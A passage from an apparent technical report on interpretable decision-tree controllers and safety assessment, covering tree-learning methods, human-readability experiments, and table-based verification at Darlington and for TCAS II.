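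With three to seven zones, the optimiser did more than 50% better than the tree in some cases, even though both considered only the two nearest zones. The tree's leaves gave a clue to the cause. On one poor flight, three of the four most active leaves assigned every turn a probability of 0.14 (one seventh), the default for a leaf without training data. The drone had drifted away from the optimiser's usual paths, so the tree had no examples to imitate there.

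*Transparent AI by Design* (Demirović, 2025) uses this kind of case to answer the charge that decision trees are brittle. A reader can work out exactly where a tree is brittle, whereas an opaque model may be just as brittle without anyone noticing. But the trees it defends have only three or four levels of yes/no tests, so at most 16 leaves. In a tree with thousands of rules, finding the leaves without data requires a program.

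### Training the tree on its own results

A small tree trained by imitation can also use its few leaves on distinctions that matter less to the task. Suppose a neural network drives the following car and, at gaps over 100 metres, switches between coasting and accelerating to save fuel. Because most recorded states have large gaps, a tree with four leaves may reproduce the fuel-saving pattern and get the braking threshold wrong. VIPER reduces this problem by giving more weight to serious mistakes, but the best small tree may still behave quite differently from the best controller of unlimited size. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to optimise the tree directly for the task.

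*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) describes SYMPOL, a method that optimizes a decision tree directly by gradient descent, the technique that trains neural networks. Gradient descent relies on how a small change in each number would affect the result, but a yes/no test either flips or stays the same. SYMPOL stores a score for each variable at every node and tests the variable with the highest score. While the tree controls the machine, the program rounds each test result to 0 or 1, which makes it an ordinary axis-parallel tree. When the program calculates an update, it ignores the rounding to get a usable gradient. A neural network estimates future rewards during training, but the finished controller does not need it.

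Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees that imitate a neural network. The scores below are averages over 25 test episodes, and higher is better. The leaf counts follow from the average numbers of nodes:

| Task | SYMPOL | Imitation, up to 5 levels | Imitation, up to 8 levels | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (maximum 500) | 500 (20 leaves) | 446 (31) | 476 (158) | 500 |
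| Acrobot | −80 (40) | −97 (29) | −75 (87) | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 (28) | −197 (30) | −150 (136) | 241 |
| Mountain-car, continuous | 94 (12) | 97 (31) | 96 (156) | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 (29) | −1,251 (32) | −854 (195) | −191 |

On the pendulum, SYMPOL's tree beat an imitation tree with almost seven times as many leaves. Marton and colleagues also ran VIPER on three of the tasks, where it did little better than plain imitation. On cart-pole, it scored 457 points with a five-level tree and 480 with an eight-level tree. The comparison with imitation trees may favour SYMPOL somewhat, because they tuned its settings in 60 trials, while the imitation trees simply copied the best networks. On lunar lander, no tree came close to the network's performance.

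Another approach trains a soft tree, then converts its weighted branches into yes/no tests. On cart-pole, a soft tree scored 500 before the conversion and 128 after. SYMPOL avoids this loss because it trains a tree with yes/no tests from the start.

Reading a small tree can also reveal a fault even when the tree scores well. In one of Marton and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. SYMPOL's tree solved the task consistently, but its tests showed that the agent only avoided lava and kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained the tree with random positions, and the new tree solved the changed grids. Neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by reading them.

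### Searching all small trees

A small tree may perform badly because it is too small or because the training failed. For very small trees, a designer can find out which by exhaustive search. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) describes a program that tries every tree up to a chosen size on a simulator and keeps the best. The program has to be able to run the simulator, but it doesn't need equations for the machine.

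For a tree of fixed shape with *n* inner nodes, *P* possible tests and *A* actions, the number of candidates is

*P*ⁿ × *A*ⁿ⁺¹.

If the following car has 20 possible gap thresholds, 10 speed thresholds and three actions, there are about 2.2 million trees with three tests and 17.7 billion with five.

Most of these trees need no simulation. Suppose a candidate tests "gap at least 10 metres", and the smallest gap that passed this test during the run was 17 metres. Raising the threshold to any value up to 17 would change no decision, so the program skips to the next value above 17. For mountain-car trees with two levels, this shortcut reduced the number of simulated trees from 518,000 to 20,000 and the running time from 4.7 seconds to 0.2. Using 100 starting states instead of one only doubled the time. But the running time rises steeply with the number of thresholds per variable. With three levels,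 going from 5 to 20 increased the average from 6 seconds to more than 7 minutes.

The search can also prove that no tree of the permitted size works. For some sets of pendulum starting states, no tree within the limits reached the goal in 10,000 steps, and Demirović and colleagues narrowed the range of starting states for their experiments. They report that performance improved as they raised the limit on tests from three to six, but they publish only the running times. The guarantee covers only the chosen thresholds and the simulated starting states. It also requires a deterministic simulator, so it would not cover a car whose surroundings behave unpredictably.

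SPOT, the method of Xiong and colleagues, can handle random transitions, but it needs a complete table of states and transition probabilities. In each round, it calculates the value of each state under the current tree, then looks for the tree that chooses the best actions according to those values. To avoid trying every tree, it divides them into groups and calculates an upper limit on the score of any tree in each group. If it has already found a tree that scores above a group's limit, it discards that group. Given enough time, each round can find the best tree for the current values. However, the whole procedure is certain to reach the best controller only if a tree of the permitted size can represent that controller, and this is often uncertain.

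Xiong and colleagues tested SPOT on nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states, allowing one hour and trees with at most eight leaves. They compared it with OMDT, an earlier method that solves the entire problem at once. SPOT's tree scored higher on five problems and lower on four. When SPOT started from a solution OMDT had found in five minutes, it scored higher on five, the same on one and lower on three. Xiong and colleagues say this second version "consistently outperforms" OMDT, but it did so on only five of the nine problems. They also report gains of 1,202% and 506%. The first is a real improvement, from 0.05 to 0.64 on a scale where the best trees reach about 1, but the second is from 0.0005 to 0.003, which are both practically zero.

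One of SPOT's trees controls a tiger that chases a randomly moving antelope on a five-by-five grid. Its eight leaves cover all 625 combinations of positions, and its score of 0.84 slightly exceeds OMDT's 0.81. Xiong and colleagues explain that in open areas the tiger moves up when it is below the antelope. But the test they give checks only whether the tiger's own height is at most 0.4, where 0 is the bottom of the grid and 1 the top. If the tiger is in the second row from the bottom and the antelope is in the row below, this rule moves the tiger away from the antelope. An axis-parallel test can't compare the two heights, and the tree has too few leaves to list all the cases.

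### Cutting a large tree down

A designer can also start with a large tree and remove the parts it does not need. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, first distil a neural network into a tree with up to 1,024 leaves. Their most successful method then runs the tree, counts how often each node is visited, and removes the least visited ones. After each cut it runs the tree again. If the average reward is too far below the previous tree's, or is below an overall floor, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

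For a lunar lander with continuously adjustable engines, the sequence includes these trees:

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The last tree keeps 3% of the original tree's leaves and 78% of its reward. Reward did not fall steadily as the trees shrank, and the tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 121. Chance may explain part of this. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each average came from 25 episodes, the difference between these two trees' averages would have a standard error of about 36 points.

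Ringer and Tokic call their acceptance rule a non-inferiority test. In statistics, such a test must show, at a stated confidence level, that the new version is worse by no more than a fixed margin. Their rule compares average rewards with a minimum and makes no allowance for chance. It also lets small losses accumulate from one cut to the next until the reward reaches that minimum.

Removing rarely visited nodes from a safety-critical controller is dangerous because the nodes that handle emergencies are rarely visited. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, and they rely on the reward check to avoid removing them. Suppose one leaf of the following car's tree prevents a collision on one trip in 1,000, and a trip with a collision earns no reward. Removing the leaf lowers the average reward by only 0.1%, which is acceptable under a rule that allows a 5% loss.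 A test of 100 trips would also have a 90% chance of including no such trip. A designer who prunes a controller should repeat the leaf-by-leaf check after every cut, or exclude the leaves that safety requirements depend on.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

Cart-pole is the most common task in these studies, and a tree needs very few leaves to solve it. Ringer and Tokic pruned a tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. Demirović and colleagues found trees with at most eight leaves that balanced the pole for 10,000 steps from the tested starting states, 20 times as long as the standard episode. The 31-leaf imitation tree that scored 446 was therefore large enough, and its low score was due to its training.

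The lunar lander results show less clearly how many leaves a tree needs. In the version with on/off engines, Ringer and Tokic's unpruned tree scored 233, while SYMPOL's tree with 28 leaves scored −57. But in the version with adjustable engines, Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree with 29 leaves scored 185, so landing may not require hundreds of leaves. The scores from the two versions are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. The kind of test may also matter, because Ringer and Tokic use a distillation method that, according to Marton and colleagues, allows a single test to combine several variables.

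Simulated robots with several joints are harder still. These are Ringer and Tokic's results before pruning:

| Robot | Tree with up to 1,024 leaves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah (running) | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The researchers suspect that the limit on leaves caused the performance losses in running and walking. Performance did not drop on the swimmer task, so having several joints does not by itself make a task too hard for a tree.

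Most of the evidence for small trees comes from simpler benchmarks. Mountain-car has two state variables and cart-pole has four, and both run in simulators that provide the exact value of every variable. Success on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how many leaves a tree needs to control a car in real traffic, where the car may have to track several vehicles with noisy sensors.

### Rapid switching and bounded motion

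A tree can also match a network's score and be harder on the machine. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, distilled a network that balances a pole by applying a continuously adjustable force to a cart. To keep the tree small, they added a variable they call pole urgency,

θ + *K* × ω,

where θ is the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity and *K* a constant. One test of this variable does the work of an oblique test, much like "*d* < 2.5*c*" for the following car. They also disturbed the network's actions at random while recording, so that the tree could learn how the network recovers from dangerous positions.

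The resulting tree has at most seven levels, so up to 128 leaves. It balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as the network did. But the network held the pole almost still, while the tree chattered, pushing the cart rapidly back and forth. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could cause severe wear on real hardware. They define a measure of chatter, the rate at which the force changes direction, but don't report its value. They suggest smoothing the force with a filter, though this also delays the controller's response and would require new tests.

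The paper's figures for the pole's movement can't all be right. It reports that the pole swings between about −0.5 and +0.5 radians (29 degrees to either side) and that this is within the failure limit of 0.209 radians (12 degrees). A swing of 0.5 radians would have ended every episode early. The intended figure may be 0.05, but an engineer could not rely on that guess.

Al-Tamari and Kadour also say the bounded swing "mathematically proves" bounded-input bounded-output stability, which means any limited disturbance causes only limited movement. Fifty simulated runs can't prove this, because they cover only 50 starting states and the disturbances that happened to occur. They are also modest statistical evidence, since a controller that fails in 5.8% of episodes would still have a 5% chance of completing 50 in a row.

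## How well people read decision trees

A small tree helps an assessor only if they read it correctly. In the few experiments that have tested this, participants almost always traced a single decision correctly through a tree with up to 11 leaves. They did much worse when judging whether a robot's rules would keep it safe.

### Simulating a model and understanding its parts

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two properties that people often call transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can consider all of it at once and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. The test "*d* < 10" has such an explanation, because "the gap is under 10 metres" makes sense without the rest of the tree.

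A large tree can be decomposable without being simulatable. Lipton notes that the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of its paths, so one could distinguish simulating the whole model from simulating one calculation. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests, but each state passes through only ten of them, so a person can follow one decision without being able to hold the whole tree in mind. Opinions differ on how much time is "reasonable" for simulating a model, but Lipton argues that human capacity is too limited for this to matter much. He concludes that decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable and that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

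Technical papers often call their trees simulatable without measuring whether people can simulate them. Xiong and colleagues write that a person can simulate a size-limited tree because one can follow the decision path by hand. A person can also do this with the tree with 1,024 leaves, so it is no reason to limit the size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes limiting tree depth as a way to ensure simulatability. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) requires only that the tree is "not too deep". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests at most two levels of tests and four leaves for a person of normal cognition. By that standard, even the original car-following tree is too deep, because it has three levels, although it has only four leaves.

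Simulatability and decomposability can both be measured. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey about mathematical formulas. The survey measured simulatability by asking people for a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable moves through an interval. An assessor faces the same two questions whenever a tree contains algebraic tests or has formulas in its leaves.

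Controllers add a difficulty that Lipton's definitions do not cover, since he mainly discusses models that judge one case at a time. To predict whether the following car hits the lorry, a reader has to find the action, calculate the next gap and closing speed, and start again at the root. At ten measurements a second, braking from a closing speed of 20 m/s takes 50 repetitions. A reader who follows one decision correctly may still fail to predict the tree's behaviour over many states, or miss a fault that ends in a collision.

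### From one decision to the whole tree

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested 69 people in Slovenia and Croatia, of whom 52 answered all the questions. Those 52 were 19 data-mining experts, 26 computing students and seven other IT specialists. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, a subject the researchers chose because everyone knows it. Respondents had to answer a practice question correctly before starting each of four tasks, which have close equivalents for the following car:

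- **Classify:** find the leaf for a given animal. (What does the car do at a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 7 m/s?)
- **Explain:** say which properties would have to change, stay the same or not matter for the animal to end up in a different class. (What would make the car coast instead?)
- **Validate:** check whether the tree agrees with a general statement. (Is the gap at least 40 metres whenever the car coasts?)
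- **Discover:** find the property that sets a few unusual members of a class apart, such as birds that cannot fly. (When does the car brake even though the gap is growing?)

| Task | Correct answers | Average time per question | Experts correct | Students correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 97.6% | 17.8 s | 99% | about 97% |
| Explain | 87.7% | 27.3 s | 96% | 83% |
| Validate | 96.0% | 15.9 s | same as students | same as experts |
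| Discover | 72.8% | 25.9 s | 89% | 64% |

These results support the claim that people can follow a path in a small tree. Piltaver and colleagues attribute the few mistakes respondents made in classifying to random slips. Accuracy fell when respondents had to compare branches, and it was lowest when they had to search the tree for an exception. Respondents rated the difficulty of that last task at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, although they got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. An assessor looking for a fault has a harder job because, unlike the respondents, the assessor doesn't know whether there is one to find.

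Even a low error rate matters when an assessor has to check every leaf. An assessor who made a mistake in 4% of leaf checks, the rate at which respondents misjudged statements, would have a 78% chance (0.96⁶) of checking a six-leaf tree without a mistake. For a tree with 100 leaves, the chance would be less than 2%. Real checks may be easier or harder than questions about animals, but this is a good reason to let a program compare the leaves with the requirements, even if the tree is small enough to read.

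Assessors can learn only a limited amount from experiments on students, because experts and students perform differently. Experts made about a third as many mistakes as students in the discover task, and Piltaver and colleagues warn that surveys of students alone could be biased. But their experts were data-mining specialists, and safety engineers may know less about trees.

### What makes a tree harder to read

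Piltaver and colleagues varied one feature at a time to see what slowed readers down. The most important feature was the depth of the deepest leaf that a reader needed to answer the question. In the classify task, greater depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated difficulty in 16. The total number of leaves mattered less when the answer was near the root and more in the discover task, where readers had to scan the entire tree. An assessor who must approve every leaf can't avoid the deep ones, so placing common cases near the root helps an operator more than an assessor.

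When respondents rated whole trees, their ratings correlated closely with the number of leaves (0.97 over 11 trees). This supports using the number of leaves as a measure of readability, but only for small trees. On average, respondents rated none of the 11 as difficult, so the correlation does not show at what size trees become unreadable.

The wording of a question had a larger effect than the shape of the tree. Respondents were slower and less accurate when they checked a negated statement. Engineers can apply this by writing requirements such as "the gap is at least 20 metres" instead of "the gap is not under 20 metres".

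Respondents also compared pairs of displays on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred a coloured diagram to plain text by 2.31 points, a tree with four leaves to one with ten by 1.92, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. These ratings are opinions about comprehensibility, and the researchers did not test whether the preferred displays led to more correct answers.

Decision tables may be easier to read than trees. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compares tables, trees and rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence, and the results favoured decision tables in which each case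 matches exactly one row. The tables of leaf regions used for the following car have this form because every state belongs to one leaf, so an assessor can have the tree and the table side by side.

In another experiment from 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models, and the students found trees easier to understand than lists of rules. Piltaver and colleagues note that this result, too, is based only on opinions.

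### Judging whether a robot's rules are safe

Participants in these experiments did not have to judge whether following the rules would lead to an accident. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes an experiment that came closer. Its 62 adult participants came from a pool of public volunteers and from research groups in formal methods, which uses mathematical logic to specify and verify systems. They judged rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting any of the stationary opponents.

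The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which is used to specify conditions that must hold throughout a given period or at least once during it. A rule might require the robot to stay in the left half of the grid for the first ten steps and reach the flag by step 20. Many routes can satisfy such rules, and a specification counted as valid only if every route it permitted won the game. For each case, participants chose from three answers: the specification is valid, no route can satisfy it, or it permits a route that loses.

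After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. On average, participants judged 13.6 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%, but approving every specification without reading it would give about 50%, because half of them were valid.

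Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the three formats, including the decision tree, though a small difference is possible. The English text contained no logical symbols, so unfamiliar notation cannot fully explain the low scores. After the experiment, participants tended to prefer the text. They disagreed most about the tree, which some called the hardest format and others the easiest.

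The tree in this experiment showed the conditions that a route had to meet, whereas a controller's tree, like the car's, gives an action for every state. A permissive controller raises a similar problem to the experiment's tree, because the reader has to consider every run it allows. A controller with one action per leaf should be easier to judge if its surroundings are predictable, since each starting state then leads to a single run. However, the robot's opponents stood still, while a lorry ahead of the car can brake at any moment. The 45% figure is therefore not an estimate of how well people would review the car's tree, but it gives reason to doubt that someone who can read every test in a tree can also foresee where the decisions lead.

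Before the experiment, Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed specifications in temporal logic were interpretable. Three cited social-science research to support their method, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

### Approval and overconfidence

The participants erred mostly by approving specifications they should have rejected. They judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but were usually wrong about those that permitted a loss. Both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations, respectively). This is the worse kind of error in a safety assessment, because approving a dangerous controller can kill people, whereas rejecting a sound one wastes time and money.

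Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. A reader of the repaired car-following tree could easily stop in the same way after checking one closing speed. At 10 m/s, the car needs 12.5 metres to match the lorry's speed and starts braking at 40 metres, so the threshold looks generous. The reader finds the collision only by trying a closing speed above 17.9 m/s.

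Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference of 0.09 standard deviations was too small to be useful. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants more familiar with the field tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). An organisation that relies on an expert's confidence would therefore have little protection against a wrong approval.

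Earlier research on specifications had similar results. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. They did better overall, but they too had more trouble recognising runs that did not satisfy the formula. In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formal specification referred to real-world things.

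That last finding complicates the advice to use meaningful names. A name like "gap" makes a test easier to read, but it may also lead the reader to judge the rule by common sense instead of calculating its consequences. For example, the leaf that lets the car coast 45 metres behind the lorry sounds reasonable to anyone who drives, so a reader may accept it without working out what happens next. Finding out which effect is stronger would require experiments that compare them.

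### Making reviewers work through examples

If reviewers stop at the first success, one remedy is to have them construct examples before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this with 55 adults, using a similar game in which a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. The specifications were longer than before and used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols. The experiment did not include decision trees.

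Participants in two groups had to draw routes on the screen before answering. They had to draw three permitted routes that won to approve a specification, or one that lost to reject it. In one of these groups, the program checked whether each route obeyed the specification. A control group only read and answered.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time for the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% ± 13% | 19.9 min |
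| Drawing routes | 66% ± 16% | 36.3 min |
| Drawing routes, checked by the program | 67% ± 16% | 40.4 min |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time participants took but did not significantly improve accuracy. Overall accuracy averaged 65%, which was better than the 50% expected from guessing. Because this experiment offered only two answers, making guesses more likely to be right, it is unclear whether these participants did better than those of 2023. The researchers excluded eight people who had given up, so the average covers only those who kept trying.

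The routes help explain why the exercise did not work. When a specification was unsafe, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than were people who rightly rejected it. They understood the rules well enough to produce three successful examples, then took these as evidence that no permitted route could fail. In the group without checking, 34% of the routes broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate.

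Accuracy depended significantly on whether the specification was valid in the 2023 experiment but not in the 2024 one, so the evidence for a general approval bias is mixed. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both experiments. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was tiny in 2023 and not statistically significant in any group in 2024.

One participant described a more promising strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A reader checking the tree for the following car could likewise search for a failure by imagining that the car is trying to hit the lorry and looking for a leaf that would let it. The best candidate is the leaf that coasts, starting from a high closing speed with the gap just above 40 metres, which is where the fault lies. One participant's comment is not evidence that the strategy works in general,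 but the strategy would be easy to teach and test.

### How professional review differs

The participants in these experiments had much less support than an assessor would. In the 2024 experiment they spent an average of two to four minutes per question, including the introduction. They had scratch paper, but no list of known hazards, no colleague to check their answers and no program to search for failures. A wrong approval cost them at most a small bonus. A professional review could be considerably more reliable, but it could also be less reliable, because a real machine moves in more complicated ways than a robot on a grid and nobody can look up the correct answer afterwards.

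Programs can check the leaves and search for collisions, but people still have to decide whether the requirements are right. Hurley and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson's view that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in implementing them. Readability is supposed to help people judge the requirements, but the participants did poorly at a similar task.

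Hurley and colleagues suggest that programs could show reviewers borderline cases automatically. For the car, a program might display, "At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car coasts until the gap is 40 metres, then brakes and hits the lorry at 8.9 m/s." A reviewer could judge this without simulating anything. They also propose testing people whose profession trains them to find loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants. Both ideas still need experiments.

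An assessment body could also measure how well its own reviewers find faults by adding trees with known faults to the ones they review. If the reviewers found 14 of 20 planted faults, they would probably miss about 30% of similar faults in real controllers. The test would also need to include sound trees, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every tree would appear to catch every fault.

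## Industrial practice and safety standards

Professional assessors have inspected branching control logic in real projects, with far more time than the participants in these experiments had. The inspection at one Canadian nuclear power station took about 35 person-years. The assessors there read tables, the industrial format most similar to a decision tree.

### Gaps and conflicts in decision tables

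A decision table lists combinations of conditions and gives the result for each, as the table of leaf regions does for the following car. Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, describe two properties that engineers at the Canadian station required of every table. If the rows have the conditions *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, then

- no two conditions *C*ᵢ and *C*ⱼ are ever true at once (disjointness), and
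- at least one of *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ is always true (completeness).

The leaf regions of a decision tree always have both properties. A person who writes a table directly can easily violate them, as in this attempt at the car's rules:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| gap under 10 m | brake |
| gap over 10 m and under 40 m, closing speed over 5 m/s | brake |
| gap over 40 m, closing speed over 5 m/s | coast |
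| closing speed 5 m/s or less | accelerate |

At a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 3 m/s, the first row makes the car brake and the last makes it accelerate. At a gap of exactly 40 metres and a closing speed of 8 m/s, no row applies. A programmer who implements this table has to choose what the car does in both cases, and may do so without noticing.

*Applications of Formal Methods to Specification and Safety of Avionics Software* (Hoover, Guaspari and Humenn, 1996), a report for NASA, describes Tablewise, a program that finds both kinds of fault and locates the part of the table responsible. Tablewise also turns a table into Ada or C code. Its inputs can take only finitely many values, so an engineer must first divide a measurement such as the gap into ranges.

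If the engineer enters "gap under 10" and "gap under 40" as two separate yes/no inputs, the program also examines the case where the first is true and the second false, which cannot occur. To prevent false alarms about such cases, Hoover and colleagues let the engineer add preconditions that exclude them. They also propose assertion tables, in which the engineer states separately what must or must not happen under certain conditions. The program compares these statements with the decision table, much as the leaf-by-leaf check compares a tree with its requirements.

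Current engineering software includes similar checks. According to Menghi, Balai and colleagues (2024), the 2022 release of Simulink, a program for modelling control systems, could check requirements tables for gaps and conflicts, but only if the requirements did not depend on the past. A plain decision tree has the same limit.

### The Darlington inspection

Canada's Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Software reads the sensors and determines whether to shut the reactor down. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes these as the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to be implemented in software. *An International Survey of Industrial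 Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives the two systems' combined size as 20,000 lines of FORTRAN and Pascal and 6,000 lines of assembler.

The regulator had no objection in principle to computers in 1982, but by the end of 1986 it found the documentation hard to review. In 1987 it hired the software researcher David Parnas, who concluded that nobody could tell from the documents whether the software was adequate. He recommended rewriting it. The operator, Ontario Hydro, refused on the grounds that the code had a good record and that a rewrite could introduce new errors. In 1989 the two sides agreed on an inspection in four steps:

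1. One team wrote the requirements as tables.
2. A second team wrote a table for each routine in the code, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs.
3. A third team compared the two sets of tables.
4. The operator presented the results to the regulator, whose consultant Richard Taylor checked the proofs and wrote many of his own.

The second step is similar to listing a tree's leaf regions, but it applies to ordinary code. If a program calculates *x* = *d* − 2*c* in one place and brakes in another when *x* is under 10, the table would contain the condition "*d* − 2*c* < 10", with no mention of *x*.

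This took an enormous amount of work because the teams had almost no software to help them. They filled 25 three-inch binders for each shutdown system. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly describes a routine with 34 executable lines whose tables ran to about 21 pages. Wassyng joined as a contractor for what was meant to be six weeks and stayed for nearly ten months.

Accounts of the cost differ widely. Craigen and colleagues report about 16 million Canadian dollars for the shutdown computers, a quarter of it for verification. Kelly, who worked on the inspection, puts verification alone at more than $18 million in one place and more than $30 million in another. His calculation for the lower figure, 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, appears to mean 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. That would be about 94 person-years of 2,000 hours each, nearly three times the figure in the survey.

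The delay may have cost more than the inspection. Craigen and colleagues estimate that problems with the shutdown software delayed the licence by at least two to three months, at $20 million a month in interest. Parnas pointed out that vibration and bearing problems were also delaying the plant.

### What the inspection found

Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that the inspection uncovered a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. An ambiguity in the documentation had caused it. In his lecture slides, *Document Driven Testing and Inspection* (2005), Parnas mentions 218 discrepancies found at a nuclear plant after six years of careful testing, and only one further error in 15 years of use and changes. The slide does not name the plant, but the dates fit Darlington.

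A discrepancy between code and requirements is not necessarily dangerous. Ontario Hydro and the software's developer, AECL, maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem, and Kelly concludes that the money bought "no increase in safety". Craigen and colleagues write that an earlier version had safety-related discrepancies and that the inspected version has no known ones. The evidence that tables expose mistakes that testing misses is therefore stronger than the evidence that these mistakes endangered the plant.

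The procedure may also have made it harder for reviewers to approve code too quickly. Parnas argues that saying "OK" is easier than looking for subtle errors and that nobody reviews a reviewer's approval, so he wants reviewers to produce a description that others can check. In the robot experiment, people still approved unsafe rules after drawing three successful routes. A table has to cover every case, and this difference may matter, but the Darlington inspection had no control group to test it.

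Kelly also notes that the inspection did not cover the kernel (the program that schedules other programs), the compiler, timing or the computer's arithmetic. Reading a decision tree does not check these either. For example, a compiler error could make the car accelerate at a leaf where the source code contains "brake".

Ontario Hydro also hired Nancy Leveson, who recommended replacing nested if-statements with fully guarded ones, in which every branch states its complete condition. A decision tree printed as nested if-else code has exactly the form she wanted to avoid. To understand the last "else" in the car's program, a reader has to remember which tests failed before it. In guarded form, the four leaves are:

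```
if d < 10: brake
if d >= 10 and d < 40 and c > 5: brake
if d >= 40 and c > 5: coast
if d >= 10 and c <= 5: accelerate
```

A program can produce both forms from the same tree. The guarded version needs an explicit default, because if the gap reading is missing, all four conditions are false and the car receives no command.

### A redesign that assessors could check

The regulator allowed full-power operation in February 1990, on condition that Ontario Hydro later redesign the software. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the licence permitted no changes in the meantime, because evaluating even a small change might have required repeating the entire verification.

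For the redesign, engineers wrote tables from the start and checked the design against the requirements, then the code against the design. The new version of the first shutdown system had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and about 40,000 lines of code, including comments. One of its tables, which selects the limit for neutron power, has four rows and is equivalent to a tree with three tests. The tests check whether the operator has requested the low-power limit, the second abnormal limit or the first abnormal limit. If the operator has requested none of these, the system uses the normal limit.

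The conditions in this table are ordinary phrases such as "low power setpoint is requested", and separate tables define each phrase exactly. Wassyng and Lawford call these phrases decisive in persuading nuclear engineers to accept the tables. But such phrases can also hide the use of memory, because the previous request stays in force when neither of the two buttons for a limit is pressed. The four rows look like a plain decision tree, but the result depends on earlier button presses, as in the car's program with the mode variable *m*.

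After the developers had finished the new software, the regulator chose one slice of it and went through only that slice with them. Wassyng and colleagues think this is enough if the regulator is already satisfied with the people and the process, because developers who cannot predict the slice have to do everything properly. Passing such an audit is good evidence of general quality but weak evidence that no faults remain. If one module in 100 is faulty and the slice covers ten modules chosen at random, the audit has about a 90% chance of missing every faulty module. An assessor of a decision tree can check every leaf, and needs sampling only for questions that this check cannot settle.

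### Tables for a collision-avoidance system

TCAS II warns airline pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. A US law required it on airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1993. Its decision logic was first written in English and later as 7,000 lines of pseudocode, a program-like notation for human readers. After almost ten years, Boeing found an error while running the logic on a simulator and recommended an independent check. The industry committee responsible then decided it needed a specification people could understand.

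*Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) presents the language that Leveson and her students used to write a requirements specification. The language describes the system as a state machine and uses tables to specify when it moves from one state to another. The tables are in disjunctive normal form, like the list of paths on which the repaired car-following tree brakes.

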